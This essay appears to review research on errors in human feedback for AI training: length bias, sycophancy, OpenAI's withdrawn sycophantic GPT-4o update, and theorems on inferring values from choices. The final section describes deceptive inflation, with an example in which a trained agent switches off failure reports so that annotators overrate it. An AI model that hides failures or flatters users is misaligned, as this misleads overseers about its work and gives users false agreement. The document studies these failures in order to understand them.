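An early measurement of the confident-answer effect comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models that are now long out of date. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error, with instructions to check on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a subset carefully themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of responses marked as containing a factual error were:

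| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Cautious responses had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only 300 responses across five styles, two of which varied the complexity of the language, so each percentage is based on roughly 60 responses. They also had a hypothesis about what they would find. Even so, the difference for assertive responses is large.

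Annotators who do notice an error may also give it little weight. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group to rate the overall quality of responses and found that a factual error lowered the rating much less than a refusal to answer did.

### Length

In the same 2023 experiments, annotators preferred longer responses until the responses became repetitive. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length on experts. Practising lawyers compared drafts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Because the better draft was almost always longer, the researchers generated versions of the weaker drafts that were longer than the best drafts, and 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 of their comparisons. They had chosen the best draft 70.3% of the time in the original comparisons, but chose it only 43.7% of the time when the weaker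 drafts were longer.

Yang and colleagues split this result with a simple model. If quality adds Q percentage points to the better draft's share and length adds L, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. But this doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer draft may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker drafts may have improved them.

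Evidence from other datasets that annotators prefer longer answers is mixed. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which compares answers to clinical cases, reports that preferred answers were systematically longer and that preference conflicted with ratings on the criteria most important for safety. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, chosen and rejected responses were nearly the same length, averaging 956 and 940 characters. The multilingual benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found the strongest human preference for length in Hindi, where people picked the longer response as more relevant 85.6% of the time. Among the AI judges it tested, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.3-70B favoured length about 10 percentage points more than people did, while two smaller models favoured it slightly less.

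Reward models can also be biased toward short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length-related biases in every reward model tested. Some developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and their models sometimes scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences released by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each of 15,000 comparisons differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a logistic model to predict the annotators' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs and being truthful both raised a response's chance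 of being chosen. Matching beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6%.

But users are often right, in which case the response should agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority verdict of human raters on 92% of 299 test items. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

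The gap also varied with the kind of claim. In HH-RLHF it was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 3.4 when they had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. Some of the preference that Sharma and colleagues measured in this dataset may therefore have been warranted. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because the gap for those invalid claims was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so annotators slightly preferred the response that agreed less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of annotators may explain such differences. A member of the public on a voting site may choose what they personally like, while an annotator in a study of values may look at the response more critically.

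Experiments also find that people prefer agreement when they talk to a chatbot themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, in both hypothetical scenarios and live conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice, so their choice may not have been an error as the previous section defines it.

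In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different sets of instructions and randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the resulting versions. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. But participants rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic one, and found it less satisfying than any of the others. Making the ordinary version more sycophantic did not raise its ratings, perhaps because it was already quite agreeable.

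The researchers measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so these participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers. The instructions also changed both the tone and the amount of agreement, so people may have disliked the tone in which the accurate version disagreed with them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

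In tests before release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. A larger trial would probably have measured users' approval more precisely and supported the same decision to release it.

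### Traits that accompany good answers

A reward model can learn an unwanted preference even if annotators make no mistakes. Suppose it scores a draft as a × quality + b × length, and in every training pair the better draft is one unit better and one unit longer. If 80% of annotators choose the better draft, the labels determine only that a + b = 1.39. A model that scores only quality and a model that scores only length can both fit these labels perfectly. This problem is called confounding, where two features vary together, so the data can't show which one matters. In the lawyers' original comparisons, the longer draft was the better one 99.3% of the time, so a reward model trained on those labels would have had almost no way to separate quality from length.

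The problem gets worse when training begins, because a model can add words more easily than it can improve an argument. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed in *Alignment Tampering* that RLHF can amplify an unwanted trait that tends to accompany better answers, since labels record which answer is better but not why.

A preference for agreeing with the user can overgeneralize in the same way. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, annotators will rightly prefer responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may then learn that agreement earns reward in general. To separate such traits from quality, the developer needs examples such as poor long drafts and responses that rightly contradict the user.

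### Telling the sources apart

A vote of 70 to 30 for answer B could mean that most annotators missed an error in B, that annotators hold different values, or that everyone prefers B but chooses the other answer by mistake 30% of the time. Developers can run several tests to find out which explanation is right, though each test misses some cases.

The cheapest check is to ask annotators the same question again later, which Ghafouri and colleagues propose as a test for non-attitudes. It also estimates ε, because someone who slips with probability ε gives the same answer twice with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 82% suggests that ε is about 10%, and agreement of 58% suggests that it is about 30%. This test measures noise well but does not detect bias. In the example of the confident wrong answer, the annotators who missed the error would miss it again and give the same answer both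 times.

Comparing different annotators can also fail to reveal a bias they share. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, lists standard measures of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement expected by chance. In one experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers scored 0.64 for agreement about factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but crowdworkers in the next experiment missed most such errors. Yang and colleagues observe that raters can agree because they all respond to the same superficial cues.

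A statistical test can reveal that something unrecorded is influencing the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores, then calculated the proportion of the variation in scores that differences between responses explained. For one version of the method, the proportion was 0.89 with helpfulness labels and 0.77 with harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two. A low figure doesn't show whether the cause is error, a difference in values or, as here, a difference in instructions.

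The order-swapping check described earlier measures any preference for the answer that comes first. If A wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, position shifts its win rate by 10 points in either direction, and A would win about 60% of the time without that effect. *PRIMEAPE* applied this check to AI judges comparing responses for relevance. The judges picked whichever response came first in both orders 17.9% of the time, and whichever came second in both orders 2.9% of the time.

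Swapping the order of two responses does not detect a bias toward a feature of the responses themselves, such as a confident tone, which is equally persuasive in either position. The experiment with lengthened legal drafts varies length instead of order, and the one with cautious and assertive instructions varies tone. But changing a response's length or tone may also change its content, which swapping the order never does.

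Researchers can measure how many mistakes annotators catch by planting errors. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes how companies that use crowdworkers have long mixed in questions with known answers to estimate the quality of each person's work. The difficulty of these questions matters. Hosking and colleagues included responses to a different prompt, and annotators correctly rated them lower over 97% of the time. The annotators were therefore paying attention, but evidently this was not enough for them to find factual errors.

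The developer can also only plant errors they have thought of, so this test misses mistakes that nobody suspects. Annotators may behave differently when they know they are looking for errors. In the 2023 experiments, people who had just checked a response for specific errors gave those errors more weight in their overall rating. On questions of taste, there may be no agreed error to plant.

The most informative test is to compare ordinary labels with those of experts who have ample time and can look things up. This can reveal consistent annotator mistakes that the developer did not anticipate. It is also expensive, and Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500 for roughly 3,000 judgements. Experts can also be biased, as the lawyers may have been about length, and *Bridging the Gap* notes that different groups of experts may disagree.

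Experts may also want something different from the annotators. If doctors prefer a cautious answer and patients a direct one, the doctors may have noticed a risk the patients missed, or they may value caution more. The withdrawal criterion from the previous section helps distinguish these cases. Patients who change their answer when told of the risk had probably missed it, while those who don't may have different values or may not have understood the explanation.

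## Whether feedback alone can separate values from errors

Most of the tests in the previous section needed something besides ordinary labels, such as planted errors or experts' time. It would help if a large enough record of people's choices could reveal by itself which choices were errors.

In his 2015 post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano explained why this is hard by describing a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this problem easy because it assumes unlimited data and computing power, but he considered it wide open.

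A perfect model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes, so a system that follows it can imitate the person but never do better. Choosing the model that predicts best, as machine learning researchers usually do, is therefore not enough. Doing better requires an error model, which specifies which parts of the behaviour to drop. In Christiano's words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." He thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

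### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a theorem about this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's values from their behaviour. An annotator's labels count as behaviour, since choosing one response over another is an action.

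They split the explanation of behaviour in two. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much the person values it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair of the two fits the person's actual policy π if

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy π for every situation, so further observation cannot help. The observer has to infer the planner p and the reward function R from π. But behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because there is always a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

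In the previous section's example, 70% of annotators chose a confident wrong answer over a correct one. They may value correctness and have been misled by the tone, or they may value confidence and have chosen well. If they switch to the correct answer once someone points out the error, that seems to rule out the second explanation. But all their choices would still be consistent with valuing confidence only in answers that nobody has challenged, though that would be a strange thing to value.

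Armstrong and Mindermann also give three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of a person.

| Planner | Reward function | What an AI system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the person's policy | 0 for everything | Anything, since all actions are equally good |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, mistakes included |
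| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person does |

Sensible explanations can have their signs reversed too, without any change in the behaviour they predict. If a person pursues R with planner p, then a planner that negates every reward before applying p produces the same behaviour from −R. The Bradley-Terry model has the same ambiguity. Its prediction depends on β(r(A) − r(B)), which stays the same if β and all the scores change sign. The recovery result in the first section avoids this only by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they value. Few would dispute that assumption, but it doesn't come from the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description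 of how things are settles how they ought to be.

### The cost of not knowing

An AI system that can't identify the right reward function might still look for a policy that does tolerably well on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that no policy can guarantee this, using a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for systems whose reward signal may be corrupt. The theorem concerns regret, the difference between what the best possible policy would earn and what the chosen policy earns:

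largest regret of the chosen policy ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy,

where both sides take the worst case over all reward functions.

The bound follows because every reward function R has a negative, −R. Suppose that under R the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns 0, and that no other reward function has a wider gap. If the system picks a policy that earns 7, its regret is 3. Under −R, that policy earns −7 and the best policy earns 0, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 for any policy, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

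The bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict that training on feedback will go this badly. If an assumption rules out −R, this argument for the bound fails.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. One might hope that this principle, known as Occam's razor, would dispose of the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four steps:

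1. Any pair that fits contains everything needed to generate π, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. A few extra instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Two minus signs add very little length, so a sensible explanation and its negated version are about equally simple.
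4. A sensible explanation, meaning one that matches human judgements about rationality, probably requires a good deal of information that π does not contain.

They prove the first three for suitable programming languages and offer the last as a conjecture. One reason they give for it is that a full account of human bias would need so much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates values from errors would have to give the size of this effect for every product and person. They also point out that thinkers have spent thousands of years looking for a simple recipe for human rationality without finding one.

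I think the conjecture is the weakest part of the argument.

 

A sensible explanation can be very long and still be the shortest one available. If people's behaviour comes from goals they pursue with limited skill, the shortest program that generates the behaviour may contain those goals and limits, in which case the degenerate pairs would have to contain them too. Physics has a similar problem in principle, since a "law" that lists every event fits all the data, but preferring simple laws has worked well for physicists.

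But this objection doesn't remove the problem of the minus signs. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, it would be only a few instructions shorter than its negated version, and a different programming language could reverse the order. A physicist who wants predictions can also use either of two theories that predict the same events, but an AI system that has to act on someone's values must choose between explanations that recommend opposite actions.

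Program length depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol "0" and every rival is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the operations that build the degenerate and negated pairs add at most c bits, for some c that seems intuitively small. This requirement is open to dispute because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. However, anyone who picks a language because it favours human-like explanations has already assumed what a human-like explanation is.

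Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the greedy pair. Its planner seems slow because it must repeat the calculation of what the person would do for each available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly longer program avoids the repetition. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone fails because the reward in the first degenerate pair is zero everywhere, and limiting the planner alone fails because a greedy planner is very short. Requiring the two parts to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a combination that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

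### Whether human planners are arbitrary

The theorem allows the planner to be any function, but human planners are surely more restricted than that. For example, we know that people who eat when they are hungry are not trying to starve and eating by mistake. But it is hard to say where this knowledge comes from if it doesn't come from observing their behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, because she is attracted to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

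Normally we could find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this relies on many assumptions about how people behave, for instance that Alice's aims stay the same from one hand to the next. Alternatively, we could look at how she reaches her decision. If she calculates odds from the cards and calls when they favour her, she probably wants the money. But we would need to know what the parts of her reasoning stand for, which is hard with a computer program and much harder with a brain.

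The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a misleading advert persuades people to buy a product. A system that assumes they are rational will infer that they like it. Given the same purchases, a system that treats choices made under the advert's influence as errors will keep its earlier estimate of what they like. Similarly, if a model learns to win annotators' approval by flattering them, a system could treat their labels as evidence of what they want or as errors caused by the flattery.

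### What people's agreement can supply

People constantly judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. In practice, this suggests asking people which choices were mistakes and generalising from their answers.

People's answers about mistakes are also behaviour, so a perverse enough planner could explain them too. A developer who relies on them assumes that people's considered judgements about mistakes are roughly right, which is a much weaker assumption than a full specification of what people value. The withdrawal criterion from the second section makes a similar assumption. A complete policy already includes an annotator's choices before and after learning of an error, and the criterion adds only that the later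 choice is the one to trust.

A follow-up post by Armstrong, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues more generally that such assumptions can be simple. It describes a short program that searches an agent's code for a component that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, it returns the first as the agent's reward function. The program can be far shorter than the reward function it finds. It would not find such clearly separated components in a human brain, but Armstrong hopes for a more elaborate version designed for people.

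People agree least about what counts as an error in the cases where their agreement would be most useful. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Another study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also tend to overlook their own biases. Nearly everyone would agree that the annotators who rewarded the robot hand made a mistake, but fewer would say the same of someone who sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

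### Assuming a known kind of bias

One way to restrict the planner is to specify a small family of biases and use the data to choose among them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) took this approach. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, it used Bayesian inference to identify biases such as short-sighted planning while also inferring what the person wanted. This method weighs each combination of bias and preference by how well it predicts the person's choices.

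They also modelled a bias called hyperbolic discounting. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the time comes, some take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A common formula for this pattern divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in days. With k = 0.2, the $110 is initially worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3, so the person prefers to wait. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 91.7, so the person takes the money now. An observer who allows for this bias can explain both choices by a single preference for more money. Otherwise, the observer would have to treat one of them as a random slip.

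The approach fails if the family of biases leaves out the actual one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through the last nights and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A system that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and a helpful system might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

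### Learning the bias from many tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so one planner must explain the person's behaviour in all of them. This assumption excludes some peculiar explanations, but not the one with reversed signs. They therefore tested two further assumptions separately: that the system knows the person's reward function for some of the tasks, or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

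The "people" were simulated agents moving around small grid mazes. Some planned perfectly, while others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and each also came in a version that chose with random noise. A neural network played the part of the planner. After inferring the rewards, the researchers computed the best plan for them and measured how much of the true reward that plan would earn. These are the averages over all 12 kinds of agent:

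| How the system modelled the agent | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed that better actions are more likely | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the theorem's effect in practice. When the agent planned perfectly, the system with no starting point predicted 72.4% of the agent's actions in rearranged mazes, compared with 63.6% for the system that started from a near-optimal planner. But the system with no starting point learned almost nothing useful about the reward, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

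However, it is unclear whether learning the bias helped. When Shah and colleagues replaced the neural network, which only approximates planning, with an exact planning algorithm that assumed a rational agent, the inferred rewards earned between 87.5% and 98.9% for the agents without random noise, even the biased ones. They conclude that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. But the exact algorithm earned less than 10% for two of the noisy agents and averaged 71.9% overall. All the agents were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that one planner explains their behavior in every task.

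### When a slightly wrong human model is good enough

No model of annotators will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small model errors can cause large reward errors, but also that under some conditions they cause only small ones. Both results assume that the correct human model would identify the reward, so they don't address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

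The bad result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed choices and any assumed model, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have a reward function very far from the inferred one. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter θ determines whether they like low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The observer sees them pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But if θ is near 0, this person hugely overvalues numbers in a tiny interval around 1, so picking 1 is strong evidence that θ is near 0. The interval can be so narrow that this quirk almost never affects what the person does.

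Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the observed choices. Their good result excludes them by requiring that the logarithm of each choice's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from the first section, here applied to the true and assumed probabilities of each action. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

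The curvature condition also excludes the planner that ignores rewards. That planner matches the person's behaviour perfectly, so its divergence is zero. But its predictions don't change with the reward parameters, so c would have to be zero too.

For a single Bradley-Terry comparison with β = 1, the curvature c is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing A. It is 0.25 when annotators split evenly but only about 0.01 when 99% of them agree, so the multiplier 2/c rises from 8 to about 200. Mistaking a true share of 70% choosing A for 71% changes the fitted gap by about 0.05, while mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.7. A small error in the assumed rate of annotator mistakes therefore matters most for the comparisons annotators find easiest.

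Some ordinary situations violate the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze in which going up is the best move if a certain reward is low or high, but not if it is in between. Someone who goes up could therefore have either a low or a high value for that reward, and a slight change in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other.

Even where the condition holds, the guaranteed accuracy can be poor. If the person has false beliefs about how their actions affect the world, the proven limit on the divergence is the size of that error multiplied by

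2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, values like those in the paper's mazes, the multiplier is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the beliefs would permit a divergence of 750, which guarantees nothing useful.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the assumed model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. But the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. A reward model for language has to score answers on every topic, and this experiment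 gives little indication of how errors in the assumed model would affect it.

### Watching choices and intervening in them

Even a known planner is not enough if the person misperceives the results of their choices. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and who learns from the outcomes which option works best. An observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option truly succeeds at rate μ, the user experiences the rate

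uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose that option A succeeds 90% of the time and option B 50%, with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8. The user experiences A as succeeding 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26) and B as succeeding 50% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5), and so comes to favour B. An unbiased user would behave the same way in a world where A succeeded 26% of the time and B 50%. An observer who takes the choices at face value will conclude that B serves this user better, even though A succeeds almost twice as often.

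Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users' choices have identical probabilities over any number of rounds. Both users begin with the same beliefs and apply the same rule for choosing. After identical experiences they hold identical beliefs, so both have the same probability of choosing any given option. Once they choose it, they also have the same probability of experiencing a success. The probabilities therefore remain the same for both users in every later round. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, programs that used the choices to identify the user were right half the time, no better than guessing.

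An undetected bias isn't always harmful. The experienced rate equals v + (u − v)μ, so it rises with the true rate μ whenever u is greater than v. In one simulated case, with u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, true rates of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60 become about 0.27, 0.36, 0.45 and 0.51. The observer can't tell that this user is biased, but would still rank the options correctly. The ranking reverses only if failures look like successes more often than successes do, which is a severe distortion. The observer misses the bias only because the true success rates are unknown, and anyone who knew that A succeeds 90% of the time would wonder why the user kept choosing B.

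The observer may learn more by interfering. In the intervention that Biechy and colleagues analyse, the observer makes an option fail several times in a row and watches whether the user abandons it. Whether this works depends on the bias:

| Bias | Watching choices only | Forcing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, and failures always look like failures (v = 0) | Cannot reveal it | Cannot reveal it |
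| Fixed, and some failures look like successes (v > 0) | Cannot reveal it | Breaks the match, but with no guarantee of how well it separates the users |
| Confirmation bias, which grows with the user's confidence in an option | Unknown | Reveals it if the user is already confident enough |

With v = 0, both users experience every forced failure as a failure, so they keep behaving alike. In the example with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, which belongs in the second row, the biased user would experience 80% of the forced failures as successes and the unbiased user none, so their choices should diverge, though Biechy and colleagues don't prove how quickly.

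They do have a guarantee for confirmation bias. An unbiased user gives up on an option that keeps failing, while a biased user who already trusts it reads the failures as successes and keeps choosing it. In one simulation, users began by expecting an option to succeed about 83% of the time. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate would fall to 23%, while the estimate of a biased user who read all 16 as successes would rise to 95%. By then, biased and unbiased users' probabilities of choosing the option differed by at least 90 percentage points. The simulated bias was extreme, with biased users initially mistaking more than 99.9% of failures for successes. Weaker biases were harder to detect.

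Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including every intervention, so intervening does not get around their theorem. Intervening helps in Biechy and colleagues' setting because they consider only a few kinds of user, all of whom want successes and choose by the same known rule. Those assumptions rule out the degenerate explanations before the observer forces any failure.

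Biechy and colleagues also acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Annotation allows a more honest intervention, because the withdrawal criterion only requires annotators to learn a true fact and choose again.

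## When annotators misjudge what the AI has done

The annotators who rewarded the robot hand believed it was holding the ball. If a developer had known this, the annotators' approval would have been good evidence that they wanted the ball held. Lang and Forré build on this idea and propose treating feedback as a judgement of what the annotator believed the AI did, not what it actually did. To do this, a developer needs a belief model, which describes what an annotator believes an AI did, given what the annotator saw.

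### Training for how good the work looks

Lang and colleagues worked out what happens when a developer ignores these beliefs. In their model, an AI system produces a course of events s, but the annotator sees only an observation o, such as a log file or the view from one camera. The annotator's belief B(s | o) gives a probability to each course of events that might lie behind the observation. The belief may be sensible or foolish, as long as the probabilities add up to one. The annotator then values the observation at the average return under that belief:

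believed return of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is the actual return. When comparing two observations, the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but with believed returns in place of actual ones.

Standard RLHF treats annotators' labels as judgements of what really happened. If each course of events always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns the return that annotators believe each course of events had, up to an added constant. Training therefore favours the policy whose work looks best to annotators. It raises J_obs, the policy's average believed return, while the developer wants a high J, its average actual return.

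The gap between them has two parts. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which the annotator overrates the policy's work, counting zero whenever they don't overrate it. The underestimation error E⁻ is the same for underrating. So

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

A policy can thus look better by doing better work, by getting the annotator to overrate it more, or by getting the annotator to underrate it less. Lang and colleagues name two ways in which this can go wrong, both defined by comparison with a reference policy:

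- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and looks better.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error but a lower actual return.

A policy that overjustifies gives up some real value to make its good work visible. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting describing last week's work. The advisor is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

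Their main theorem is that a trained policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best but looks worse. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so by the equation above its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification.

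The theorem doesn't quantify the lost value, and it applies whether or not the AI intends anything. Lang and colleagues take deception to mean systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and trial and error can lead to that without a plan. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it learns from the same judgements.

The one exception is an annotator who knows exactly how the AI tends to behave and reasons perfectly about probabilities. For them, J_obs would equal J even if they saw nothing, because they could work out the policy's average return. Limited views are harmful because annotators don't know the policy well enough to infer what they can't see.

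### An installation that may fail

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI agent that installs software while the annotator reads the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install a second program that needs the driver. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off failure reports before trying the second installation. A failure then leaves no message in the log, and subtracts a further r because the annotator dislikes unreported failures. A success appears in the log either way.

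If the log mentions only the driver, the annotator can't tell whether the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or failed without reporting it, for a total of −4 − r. Let q be the annotator's suspicion, the probability they give to an unreported failure. The believed return is then

1 − q(5 + r).

A reported failure has a return of −4, and the annotator knows it. An unreported failure therefore looks better than a reported one whenever 1 − q(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

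q < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the annotator would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before reporting looked better. With r = 5, a suspicion above 50% would be enough. Suppose that the second installation succeeds half the time, that r = 1 and that the annotator's suspicion is 50%:

| After installing the driver, the agent | Average actual return | Average believed return |
|---|---|---|
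| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second program and reports failures | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second program with reports off | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent should try the installation and report any failure, but it learns during training to turn the reports off. This policy is an example of deceptive inflation because the annotator overrates it by 1.5 on average.

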